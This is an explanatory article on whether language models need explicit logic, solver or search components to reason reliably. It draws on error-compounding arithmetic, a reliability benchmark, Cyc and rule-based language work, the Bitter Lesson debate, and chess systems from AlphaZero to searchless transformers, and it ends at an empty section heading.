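# Do language models need an explicit logic or search component to reason reliably?

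## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

A language model is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next token, a short piece of text. It answers a question by generating tokens one after another. Nobody programs the rules of logic or arithmetic into it, so it learns whatever reasoning it does from examples. Researchers disagree about whether that is enough for reliable reasoning. Some think a system also needs a part that people write explicitly, such as a set of rules, a search procedure, a logic solver or a program that checks answers. They call the combination neurosymbolic AI. Others expect learning and computing power to be enough, and expect the hand-made parts to hinder the system.

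### One puzzle, answered three ways

Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev run a race with no ties. Ana finishes before Ben. Chloe finishes immediately after Ben. Dev is not last. Who comes third?

A model on its own answers in words. Current models usually write out intermediate steps first, called a *chain of thought*. For example, a model might write, "Ben has Ana ahead of him and Chloe behind him, so he is second or third. If he were second, Chloe would be third and Dev last, which the puzzle rules out. So Ben is third." A *reasoning model* is a language model that has had extra training, usually by rewarding successful attempts, to write long chains of thought. The model produces every step by the same token-by-token prediction, so any step can be wrong, and no other program checks it.

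The model can also write a short program that goes through all 24 finishing orders and discards those that break a condition. When a Python interpreter runs the program, two orders remain, and Ben is third in both. This is a crude *explicit search* because a separate algorithm generates and tests the alternatives, whereas the model working alone weighed them in its own text.

Or the model can write down only the constraints an answer must satisfy, without saying how to find it. It represents each runner's place as a number from 1 to 4 and states that A < B, that C = B + 1, that D ≠ 4, and that all four places differ. A program called a *solver* then finds values that satisfy these constraints. Researchers call the translation step *formalization*. *SatLM* (2023) compared these three routes on the much weaker models of its day. The solver route did best except on school arithmetic under one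 of the two ways of sampling answers.

The interpreter and the solver are both *symbolic components*, programs that manipulate explicit symbols by stated rules. They work only on the input they receive. Suppose the model translates "immediately after" as just "after", C > B. The order Ana, Ben, Dev, Chloe then also fits, and a solver that returns the first solution it finds may put Dev third. The solver worked correctly, but the formal version did not match what the sentence meant, which is a failure of *translation fidelity*. An *exact checker* accepts an answer only if it meets a formal specification, so it also depends on translation fidelity. One example is a proof assistant such as Lean, which mechanically checks every step of a mathematical proof. A *learned scorer* is a neural network that estimates how good an answer is, and it can be wrong even when it receives the question intact.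 The *harness* is the ordinary software that runs the model's program, returns the result and enforces limits.

### Where the symbolic part sits

A neurosymbolic hybrid joins a neural network with a symbolic component, and the two can be joined in different places. Rules can be built into the network itself, and *Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez, 2025) describes algorithms that turn a set of rules into a network's architecture and starting weights, which are then refined with data. Rules can also be applied in training, where developers penalize outputs that break a rule, or use a symbolic program to produce or mark the examples. A network trained this way may still not obey the rule, as Belle and Marcus (2026) concede in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*. Finally, the symbolic component can run while the system is answering, as the interpreter and the solver do in the race puzzle.

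A system can use symbolic components in more than one place. AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's solver of olympiad geometry problems, learned from synthetic problems that a symbolic language produced, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a reprint of a Nature feature from November 2025. It also works with a symbolic deduction engine to search for proofs. In *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025) instead sort the methods by direction: Symbolic→LLM, LLM→Symbolic and LLM+Symbolic, where LLM means large language model.

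Where the symbolic part is used affects how to interpret the evidence. A model that solves the race puzzle without tools may have learned from thousands of answers that an exact checker marked right or wrong. Its success would be evidence that it does not need a symbolic part when answering, but would not show whether it needed one in training.

Researchers disagree about how loosely a neural network and a symbolic component can be connected and still count as neurosymbolic. Belle and Marcus call it a "nuanced point of debate" whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver, and do not settle it. According to d'Avila Garcez, a model that writes code and has it executed can qualify, but a neural network does not qualify just because it is written in Python or takes in and puts out symbols. Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, calls Claude Code, Anthropic's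 coding agent, "plainly neurosymbolic". On that reading, many commercial systems are already hybrids, and "do models need a symbolic part?" becomes a question about what to call them. Asking about one named component at a time is more informative.

### Necessary, helpful, cheaper

People make three different claims about a given component. If it is *necessary*, no model can reach the required level of reliability without it. A single model that reaches that level without the component would refute this claim, while the failures of today's models support it only weakly, because later models may succeed. If the component is *helpful*, the same model does better with it than without it, which can be tested by comparing the two directly. If it is *more efficient*, a model that uses it reaches the same level with less data, computing or labor.

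The computer scientist Jiayuan Mao described to Nature a system that answers questions about objects in a picture, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. A neural network recognizes the objects, and a symbolic algorithm reasons about their relations. By Mao's account, a pure neural network needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy on this task. The hybrid needs a tenth of that, and with a hundredth it still reaches 92%. This is good evidence that the symbolic part reduces the training data needed, but also evidence that it is unnecessary for this task, since the pure network can reach 99% without it.

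Whether a logic or search component is necessary also depends on the standard of reliability. AAAI (2025), a panel report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, distinguishes sound formal reasoning, whose conclusions are guaranteed to follow from the premises, from reasoning that is "merely plausible". A model that only generates text does not meet a standard that requires this guarantee, however often it is right. Whether it meets a standard that requires only a very high success rate has to be measured.

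### Reliability and average accuracy

Reliability here means being right every time, across repeated tries at a task and small variations of it. Average accuracy can miss differences in consistency. A system that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest scores 50%, as does one that solves every task on half of its attempts. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two with a consistency score, which is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of successful runs on each task. The first system scores 1 and the second 0. Consistency alone is not enough, since a system that always fails also scores 1. They also consider robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and limits on the harm a failure does. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that gains in accuracy had brought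 only small gains in reliability.

The difference is large when reasoning is long. Suppose an answer takes N steps, each step fails independently with probability ε, and the answer is right only if every step is. The chance of success is then (1 − ε)^N. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows that this never exceeds e^(−εN). If each step is 99% reliable, a 100-step answer is right about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step answer about once in 23,000 runs. For a 100-step answer to be right 99% of the time, the error rate per step has to fall to about one in ten thousand.

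This is arithmetic, and it holds only as far as its assumptions do. One of them is that nobody catches and repairs errors. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, dropped it. Their task was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves discs between three pegs and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one; with 20 discs it takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate model call and sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of any other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and in the worst case all wrong answers agree, the vote picks the right one with probability

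1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

For p = 0.99 and a lead of four votes, the vote goes wrong about once in a hundred million steps, so a run of a million moves would succeed about 99% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues completed the puzzle without an error, using fairly small, non-reasoning models. The vote counter is ordinary code that contains none of the puzzle's rules.

Voting also assumes that errors are independent, and it can fail badly when they aren't. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the one-move-per-call method on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces. The models made almost no errors on most moves, but they got a few moves wrong more than half the time, and in the same way. When p is below 0.5, the formula predicts that voting lowers accuracy. If the model gets a move right 40% of the time, the right move is the first to lead by four votes only about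 16% of the time. Pushkin and Abbé got further, also without a solver, by having the model predict eight moves ahead and keeping only predictions that agreed with the moves already made. OpenAI's o4-mini then solved a 195-move version, where the one-move method had failed on anything longer than 143 moves.

So the 37% is a reference point. If each of a hundred steps fails 1% of the time, the whole chain can succeed anywhere from 0% to 99% of the time, depending on whether the errors are spread across all the runs or concentrated in a few. The symbolic-methods advocate d'Avila Garcez argues that a chain of exact rules applies in the same way at any length, so errors stop accumulating. The remaining question is how well the rules describe what they represent.

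### How reliable current models are without tools

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, Google, November 2026) measured reliability on questions that people find easy. Its 544 prompts come in families of four, each with one question and three close variants that change details such as names or layout. Eighteen models tried each prompt six times, without search or code execution. The best five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The strict measure requires four correct tries on each of the four prompts in a family, sixteen in a row, and the same five models averaged 86% on it. The leader, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

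That last figure illustrates errors that are not independent. Astra is right on 97.8% of single tries, and if its errors were independent, sixteen tries would all succeed only 70% of the time. It does much better because its mistakes are concentrated on the same few prompts. It solves 97.9% of prompts at least once in four tries and 97.5% on all four, so retrying or voting would gain almost nothing for this model. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model never got right and half from prompts that it got right on some runs but not others.

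Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. One question is how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. A logic solver would not fix a miscount here, because it would compute correctly from the wrong number of mugs. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered version it was given, a misreading that could easily carry over into a formal translation. The models almost always solved the logical deduction problems, the category in which the human volunteers were least accurate.

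The exam is deliberately hard, including only prompts that at least one of a handful of earlier models got wrong, so the scores do not describe everyday use. People were right 91% of the time on the original questions, with one try each. The models had no tools, so the exam gives a lower bound on what models can do by themselves and does not estimate what a symbolic component would add.

### Who holds what

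Belle and Marcus claim that neurosymbolic AI is "likely necessary for progress" but "not sufficient on its own". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is the best-known advocate of hybrids. In an interview with Hoffmann, *'Not on the Best Path'*, he compared language models to fast, automatic thinking and classical AI to slow deliberation, and said the human mind combines the two.

Most of the field seems to be on that side, judging by AAAI's survey of its members, which Nature reported in November 2025. Of those who answered, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic. But that majority is only about 160 people, because only about 55% of the 475 respondents took the questions on reasoning. It is also unclear what half of the techniques would mean in a working system. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models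 achieving AGI* reported that, on a separate question, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Neither question was about reliability, and both predate the models in Kelly and colleagues' exam.

Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, thinks it is enough for symbols to be helpful, and would add them only where they are. "I'm a magpie," Kaelbling told Nature. "I'll do anything that makes my robots better." Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning. This objection seems to apply more to rules inside the network than to a model that calls a solver. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, makes the broadest objection, that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". This view goes back to Sutton's 2019 essay, "The Bitter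 Lesson", and to what happened in fields such as computer chess.

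## Specifying the rules: chess compared with language

People on both sides of this dispute cite chess. The strongest chess programs combine hand-written rules and search with a neural network, which is possible because programmers can write down all the rules of the game. How far their success carries over to language depends on how much of language people can specify in the same way.

### What a game-playing program needs

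A program that finds moves by search needs a formal description of the game. The standard version, as in University of Washington's *CSEP 573 Lecture Notes 3* (2025), comes down to five ingredients if the state also records whose turn it is:

- the state, a complete description of the current situation;
- a generator of legal moves, which lists everything the player may do in that state;
- the result of each move, meaning the state it leads to;
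- a test for the end of the game;
- a score for each finished game, such as 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss.

A program given the rules of chess can, in principle, follow every line of play to its end, score it, and work backward to the best first move, assuming the opponent also plays as well as possible.

All five can be specified exactly for chess. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, chose the game as a first problem for machines partly because its moves and its goal are "sharply defined". The state must include more than the positions of the pieces. A player may castle only if the king and rook have not moved, may capture a pawn *en passant* only right after it has advanced two squares, and can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Shannon therefore added to the state whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved,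 the last move, and a count of moves since the last capture or pawn move. For simplicity, Shannon ignored the draw by repetition, which would also require a record of earlier positions.

python-chess, a free library for the Python programming language, now offers the five ingredients as ready-made commands. One lists the legal moves, another makes a move and updates the board, and others report whether the game is over and who won. Sunfish, a complete chess-playing program, takes only 131 lines of Python, including its search. It covers every rule except the 50-move draw and has a rating above 2000 on the website Lichess, well above the average player there.

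Writing down the rules does not by itself produce good play. Shannon called it "trivial" to make a machine play legal chess and impractical to make one play perfectly. With about 30 legal moves per turn and 40 moves by each side, there are about 10^120 lines of play, and a machine that examined one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A real program has to look only a few moves ahead and then estimate who is ahead. Shannon's estimate gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracted half a point for each weak pawn, and added a tenth of a point for each available move. Shannon warned that such principles have only "a kind of statistical validity" and that each probably has counterexamples.

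Even in chess, only part of the knowledge is exact. The rules about which moves are legal and who has won have no exceptions, but advice about good play has many, and nearly everything in language is like that advice.

### A conversation, a legal question and a word problem

A program can store every word of a conversation, but the state is still incomplete because a good reply also depends on what the other person knows, wants and has left unsaid. The possible moves are easy to generate if any string of tokens counts as one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 replies of twenty tokens, and no rule separates the sensible ones from the rest. Adding a reply to the transcript is trivial, but no rule gives its effect on the listener. A conversation ends when people stop talking, and no rule scores the result the way checkmate decides a chess game. A program can still search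 through possible texts, but it needs some inexact way to judge them.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the well-known example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Suppose someone rides in on an electric scooter. The state includes facts that the parties may dispute, and nobody can list all the allowed moves, because a lawyer may appeal to the purpose of the rule, earlier cases, a dictionary or a new analogy. Unlike a conversation, the case has a definite end and result, because at some point a court decides and no appeal remains. But the court's decision serves as both the end test and the score. A search program would need to consult the court thousands of times while comparing arguments, but it can only predict what the court would decide.

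A school word problem comes much closer to chess. Suppose a school is taking 160 pupils to a museum in buses with 40 seats each and needs to know how many buses to order. Once somebody has written 40n ≥ 160, all five ingredients are present. The inequality is the state, the rules of algebra supply the moves and their results, and the program can check the answer, n = 4, by substitution. The difficult step is translating the words into the inequality. If any teachers are coming, the school needs a fifth bus, and checking the answer against the inequality would not reveal that. The right formal version depends on who is asking, because a textbook author expects 4 and a school secretary would order 5.

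### What a formula keeps and what it loses

Logic was supposed to solve this problem by giving each sentence an exact form. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, compare two sentences with the same grammar, "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother". Write king(x, y) for "x is y's king", ∀ for "for every", ∃ for "there is", → for "if … then" and ↔ for "exactly when". The sentence about the king then has at least three translations:

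- *A king each:* ∀y (Swede(y) → ∃x king(x, y))
- *A shared king:* ∃x ∀y (Swede(y) → king(x, y))
- *One shared king and no other:* ∃x ∀y (Swede(y) → ∀z (king(z, y) ↔ z = x))

The formula in which each Swede has a king is true, but it doesn't imply that any two Swedes have the same king. The formula in which all Swedes share a king does imply this, but it allows for additional kings. Adding the condition that they have no other king rules those out, but makes the formula false of anyone who has lived under two kings, such as a Swede born in 1960, so it needs a date as well. Lenat and Marcus would leave uniqueness out of the formula and state it separately, as a rule of thumb that people generally do not have two different kings at the same time.

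The shared-king pattern, applied to mothers, would make all Swedes siblings. People avoid that mistake because they know about families and monarchies, not because the grammar helps them. A single word can also lead to wrong inferences. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, give the example of a bottle that contains wine and wine that contains alcohol. A program that treats the two uses of "contains" alike might conclude that someone can empty the wine by pouring out the alcohol.

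In these cases a careful translator can find an acceptable formula. "People love their children" is harder, because it is true in general and has exceptions. Lenat and Marcus write it as

∀x ∀y (Person(x) ∧ parent(x, y) → loves(x, y)),

where ∧ means "and". One parent who does not love a child makes this false. If a program holds both the rule and the fact about that parent, it holds a contradiction, and in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

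One repair is to add "unless x is an exception", but in standard logic the program then can't conclude anything about a parent until it has proved that the parent is not an exception. Logicians have designed systems that assume the normal case until there is evidence against it. These systems give up a basic property of standard logic, that new information never overturns a valid conclusion. Somebody also has to write down the exceptions, which can have exceptions of their own. Lenat and Marcus mention that teachers mostly sit, that gym teachers do not, and that a particular gym teacher who is recovering from an injury may. Their system prefers the more specific rule when two conflict. That resolves the gym teacher example, but not a standard puzzle about Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually are not, and neither rule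 is more specific than the other.

Another fix is to attach a probability to the rule. Belle and Marcus point out that logics with probabilities were too slow for large problems, and that their designers mostly didn't address where the probabilities would come from. A figure such as 95% also doesn't show which parents are the exceptions, which may be what the user needs to know.

Exceptions matter more as reasoning gets longer. In an example from Lenat and Marcus, a person sees their daughter take her first step, and a program has to work out whether the person is smiling. It assumes the person is not, combines this with premises such as "people love their children" and "when something makes you happy, you smile", and reaches a contradiction. Every deduction is valid, but Lenat and Marcus call the result an argument, not a proof, because the premises are only usually true. As with unreliable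 steps, the chance that all the premises hold shrinks as the chain grows. With twenty independent premises that each hold 95% of the time, it is 36%. D'Avila Garcez's argument for chains of exact rules therefore does not extend to rules of thumb, even if a program applies them exactly.

Lenat and Marcus could name only a few things that are true without exception, including the sum of two integers, the spelling of "misspell" and the rules of chess. They specified today's rules of chess, since the rule that a game is drawn after 75 moves without a capture or pawn move was added in 2014.

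### Language rules written by hand

In 1950 Shannon listed translation and logical deduction among the problems machines might take on after chess, and thought both possible in the immediate future. For about four decades, most work on language relied on writing rules. In 1954 researchers at Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated about sixty Russian sentences into English using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, and many people expected a general solution within a few years.

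In work published in the early 1970s, the logician Richard Montague paired each rule of grammar with a rule for building a logical formula, so that the way a sentence was put together determined its formula. The method covered a fragment of English with a few dozen words. For "John seeks a unicorn" it produced two formulas, one in which John is looking for a particular unicorn and one in which any unicorn would do and there may be none. This showed that at least part of English can have semantics as precise as those of a formal language. But the method did not determine which reading was intended, and every new word or construction needed new rules.

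Around 1970 Terry Winograd at MIT built SHRDLU, a program that discussed a simulated table of colored blocks with its user. It carried out typed commands, worked out what "it" referred to, asked for clarification and answered questions about why it had moved a block. Its world was as well specified as a chess game, with a complete record of where every object was, a short list of possible actions and the exact result of each. Nobody managed to extend the method to ordinary conversation, where no such record exists.

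Douglas Lenat tried to write down the missing knowledge in logic. He began the Cyc project in 1984 and continued it for the rest of his life. Cyc's staff looked for places in ordinary texts where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse, but if "roof" replaces "head", it refers to the barn. So the staff recorded that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then generalized each fact as far as it remained true by default. Generalizing greatly reduced the number of rules. Telling the 10,000 most common kinds of living things apart pair by pair would have required on the order of a hundred million rules. The staff instead used one, which states that any two groups in the biological classification are separate unless one is part of the other.

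Cyc's website now lists more than 25 million axioms. According to Lenat and Marcus, the knowledge base took 2,000 person-years to build, and larger teams got less done in total. Using the axioms was also difficult. In principle, Cyc could answer any question with a general theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from any set of logical formulas. In practice, Lenat reported that more than a million queries in a row that reached the prover ran out of time, and that the team switched it off around 2013. Cyc relied instead on more than 1,100 specialized reasoners, many of which handle small problems with exact rules. For example, one solves quadratic equations, one balances chemical equations, and one follows chains of location from Austin to the Milky Way.

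Most outside assessments of Cyc are unfavorable. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the cost at 200 million dollars and concludes that the project failed, with no evidence of general intelligence. Scientific American quotes Kaelbling as calling the attempt to turn common sense into math "almost surely a bad idea". Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, is more favorable, calling Cyc "a magnificent experiment" that demonstrated the need for frameworks beyond logic alone. However, Wolfram never managed to use Cyc and has long developed a different approach to representing knowledge. The secrecy of the company behind Cyc makes these judgments hard to check.

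Lenat said in 1995 that experience would show how far people could get with something simpler that lacked common sense. Chaudhri and colleagues, who want a new shared knowledge base, think the question is still open. But they list translation, information retrieval and speech understanding among Cyc's original uses, and credit much of the progress on them to neural networks, automated agents and simpler databases of facts. For those uses, at least, a hand-built store of common sense has proved unnecessary.

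By 2023 Lenat wanted to combine the two approaches. As a test, Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to translate a question into Cyc's logical language, CycL. The question was whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The output looked right at first, but it had the date touching the object, gave several predicates the wrong names or arguments, and left out "you". A program can detect a nonexistent predicate or a date in a place reserved for a person, but it could miss the omission of "you", because a formula without it can still be well formed. Lenat and Marcus still thought that correcting such drafts might take less work than having Cyc translate from English unaided. Their test is a single example from a model that was already three years old, so it gives little evidence of the error rates of current models, which researchers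 have now measured directly.

Meanwhile, learned systems had taken over translation and parsing (working out a sentence's grammatical structure). Around 1990, IBM researchers built a translator that used the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament to estimate which English words correspond to which French ones. Google replaced a rule-based translator with a statistical one in the 2000s and moved to neural networks in 2016. Linguists marked the grammatical structure of about a million words of newspaper text by hand, and parsers trained on these examples overtook those with hand-written grammars. The trained parsers still relied on human knowledge of grammar, but it was supplied as examples instead of rules. Today's language models learn translation and grammar mostly from plain text.

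### The bitter lesson and its critics

Sutton (2019) generalizes from this kind of history in *The Bitter Lesson*, arguing that general methods that can use ever more computing power win in the long run, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Sutton grants that building in human knowledge of a subject always helps in the short term, but argues that progress then levels off and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way. In terms of the three claims, Sutton accepts that hand-written knowledge is helpful for a while but denies that it is necessary.

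Sutton's essay names "search and learning" as the two methods that seem to benefit from more computing without limit, so it does not argue against search. Its leading example is the 1997 defeat of the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by a program that relied on massive, deep search and hardly at all on learning. Researchers who had tried to program human understanding of chess were less successful. Scientific American misdescribes this example when it says the winning programs "were simply fed lots of game data", which makes the essay seem to favor learning alone.

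Sutton's essay counts most directly against projects like Cyc, hand-written grammars and formulas like Shannon's. Its implications for logic solvers are less clear. A solver's algorithm contains no knowledge of races or bus trips, and it is itself a form of search that can make use of more computing power. People do write the description of each problem by hand, but if a language model writes it instead, little of what Sutton objects to is left.

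Critics such as Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, reply that the winning systems contain more human design than Sutton allows. Bailey (2019), in *The Wrong Classroom*, summarizes Brooks's argument as the claim that search and learning succeeded only because people made the right design choices. Sutton's own example from computer vision supports this, since modern image-recognition networks have convolution built in, meaning they look for the same pattern everywhere in the picture. But convolution is far more general than a rule about horses and barns, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as built-in knowledge.

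Another reply points to Stockfish, the leading chess program, which combines a neural network with a coded tree of legal moves. Its history supports both sides. Until 2020 it judged positions with a formula that experts had written and tuned, a far more elaborate descendant of Shannon's. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes the neural network that its developers then added for the same job, trained on millions of scored positions. They deleted the formula in 2023. Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases* documentation puts the formula about 250 rating points behind the network, so by the standard rating calculation the network version would score about 81% in a match between the two. The developers kept the exact rules and the search, which are still at the core of the program. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, continues to win the main computer chess championships.

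The developers replaced the advice about good moves, as Sutton would have predicted, but kept the rules, which have no exceptions. This shows that a coded move tree helps a neural network play the strongest chess. A network doesn't need one to play well, though, since some have learned to play strong chess without search. We can also infer little about language in general from chess, because nobody can write the equivalent tree for a conversation.

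### Where the rules can be complete

Some uses of language have all five ingredients, or nearly all, and computer code is the largest of these. A programming language has a written definition, and an interpreter computes exactly what each instruction does. The score is often the weak point, because tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and a program can pass them all and still not do what its user wanted.

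A formal proof has no such gap once the theorem is in formal language. In Lean, the state is the list of statements that remain to be proved, and a move is a proof step. Lean updates the list after each step, and the proof is finished when the list is empty. A person still has to check that the formal theorem means what the mathematician intended. Logic puzzles such as the race in the previous section are similar, since their writers usually make sure that the conditions determine a single answer.

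Regulations are a mixed case. Chaudhri and colleagues name income tax as an area where curated rules work better than learning from data, because the rules are available and people need accurate answers that they can trace. A program can calculate the tax exactly once somebody has put every amount in the right category. But the rules don't always settle the category. US law lets a business deduct expenses that are "ordinary and necessary", and whether a particular dinner with a client qualifies is a question like that of the scooter in the park.

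## Learning rules from examples instead of coding them

Chess is a good test of whether a network can learn rules from examples, because programmers can write down its rules exactly. A program can check whether each move is legal, and a chess engine can rate how good the move is. DeepMind has built several chess systems that differ in how much of the game is coded into them.

### Coded rules, a learned model and no search

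AlphaZero (2017) learns its strategy, but the rules of the game are written in code. Its neural network estimates who will win from a given position and which moves are worth considering. A tree search then follows the promising moves several turns ahead, and at every step ordinary code lists the legal moves, updates the board and detects checkmate. AlphaZero plays millions of games against itself and trains the network to predict the moves the search chose and the result of each game.

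MuZero (2020) also learned a substitute for the rules. One network turns the position into a list of numbers. Another takes those numbers and a move, and predicts the numbers for the next position. A third uses the numbers to estimate who will win and which moves look good. The search runs on these predictions instead of a coded board, so it can consider an illegal move or play on after a checkmate. MuZero soon learns to give illegal moves almost no weight, because they never occur in the games it learns from. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and slightly surpassed it at Go. Its search worked without coded rules, but MuZero still learned from a program that applied the rules exactly. That program listed the legal moves on the actual board and decided who had won each training game.

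In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues kept the coded list of legal moves but removed the search. They had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position from ten million human chess games on Lichess, which would take a single machine about 24 years. This produced 15.3 billion examples, each with a position, a move and Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after that move. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to predict the estimate. During play, code lists the legal moves, the transformer scores each one, and the program plays the move with the highest score.

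The transformer can't be playing from memory, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. It found the full solution to 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33% of their starting positions were in the training data. Against people on Lichess it reached a blitz (fast chess) rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It had a little help from other software. The transformer sees only the current position, so separate code checks for repeated positions. In overwhelmingly won positions it tended to play on without finishing the game, so Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish confirm the win and choose among the transformer's top five moves.

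### What the 2895 rating can be compared with

Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, quote ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero, from an April 2026 list of chess engines. These ratings can't meaningfully be compared with the transformer's Lichess rating, because a rating measures results against a particular group of opponents at a particular speed, and the engines on that list play each other. On Lichess, the transformer was rated 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games that programs play on, that programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that people and programs rarely play each other, so the two ratings may not be comparable.

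Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament of 22,000 games in which all the systems played each other, which puts them on one scale:

| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, value network only | no | 1992 |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | no | 2299 |
| Leela, value network only | no | 2418 |
| AlphaZero, 400 search steps per move | yes | 2470 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms for each legal move | yes | 2711 |
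| Leela, 400 search steps per move | yes | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 s for each position | yes | 2935 |

The comparison is imperfect, since some of the systems take the full game history as input and the transformer does not. The cleanest comparisons are between versions of the same system with and without search. Search adds 440 Elo points to Leela's value network and 478 to AlphaZero's. Under the standard formula, a player rated d points higher has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, so the version with search would score about 93% against the version without it for Leela and 94% for AlphaZero. Search is therefore very helpful in chess, though it is not necessary for playing fast games at grandmaster level.

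Making the transformer's training data still required search, however. Stockfish's search produced every example, and the transformer learned to approximate the result in a single pass. The number of layers also mattered. Among smaller versions with equal numbers of parameters, puzzle accuracy was 55% with 2 layers and 81% with 16, and did not improve with 32. More layers allow more steps of computation in sequence, which may let a network do something like a short search internally.

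### Positions unlike the training data

The transformer in that study could not make an illegal move because it only scored moves from the coded list. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer of the same size to predict Stockfish's move without such a list, so it could output any move, legal or not. They also removed from the training data about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn promotion, such as boards with three white queens, to test the transformer on arrangements it had never seen.

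On 1,000 ordinary positions, all of the network's moves were legal, and 56% matched Stockfish's first choice. On boards with more pieces of one type than a normal game starts with, 97.2% were legal and 30% matched. On the most extreme boards, which had up to fifteen white knights and four white rooks, 90.2% were legal and only 2% matched. The network had learned the rules well enough to apply them in strange positions, but much of its judgment about good moves did not carry over.

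Small error rates add up over a game. When Mészáros and colleagues had the network play whole games, its moves were legal 99.92% of the time in ordinary chess, 99.36% in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, and 95.96% in Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king. If errors were independent, a player making 40 moves would make no illegal ones in about 97% of ordinary games, 77% of Chess960 games and 19% of Horde games. A coded move generator makes no such errors, because it applies the same rule for how a knight moves however many knights there are.

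A coded engine has a different weakness, because it stops working when the rules change until a programmer updates it. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde, because Black wins by capturing all the pawns and Stockfish is built to pursue checkmate. Somebody had to write a separate program, Fairy-Stockfish, to handle the new objective. The transformer played Horde without any changes, but badly, winning 107 of 500 games against deliberately weakened versions of Fairy-Stockfish.

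### How general language models play

Most language models have seen chess only as part of ordinary text. Ruoss and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a 2023 OpenAI model, by having it continue the written record of a game, and it reached a Lichess rating of 1755 against other programs. They left out GPT-4 because earlier tests had found that it struggled to finish a game without an illegal move. OpenAI's o3 won a 2025 chess exhibition held by the data-science site Kaggle, but Dionisopoulos and colleagues report that leading reasoning models there still often made illegal moves or simple blunders. One reason they give is that developers rarely emphasize chess in training, although there are plenty of game records.

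They then tested how much targeted training would help Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. They first trained it on chess examples, then used reinforcement learning, with a chess engine scoring its answers. The trained model beat gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model, on several chess tests, but did poorly in full games against o3. The kind of example mattered a great deal. One set spelled out a search in words, including the branches it abandoned and why. Training on this set alone made the model worse, apparently because most of the text was stock phrases that the model soon memorized. Examples that gave only the answer, either the best move or the best sequence of four to six moves by the two sides, worked better.

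After reinforcement learning, the model trained on single best moves often wrote reasoning that did not fit the move it then played, while the model trained on sequences was about as strong and mostly kept its reasoning consistent with its moves. Another language model judged the consistency, so the measure is rough. Still, the result shows that a model can get better at choosing moves without its written steps explaining the choice.

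These results show that a model can describe the rules of a game and still break them. They don't establish a limit on what language models can do, because the models had little knowledge of chess and a small one improved quickly with training.

### Long chains and their parts

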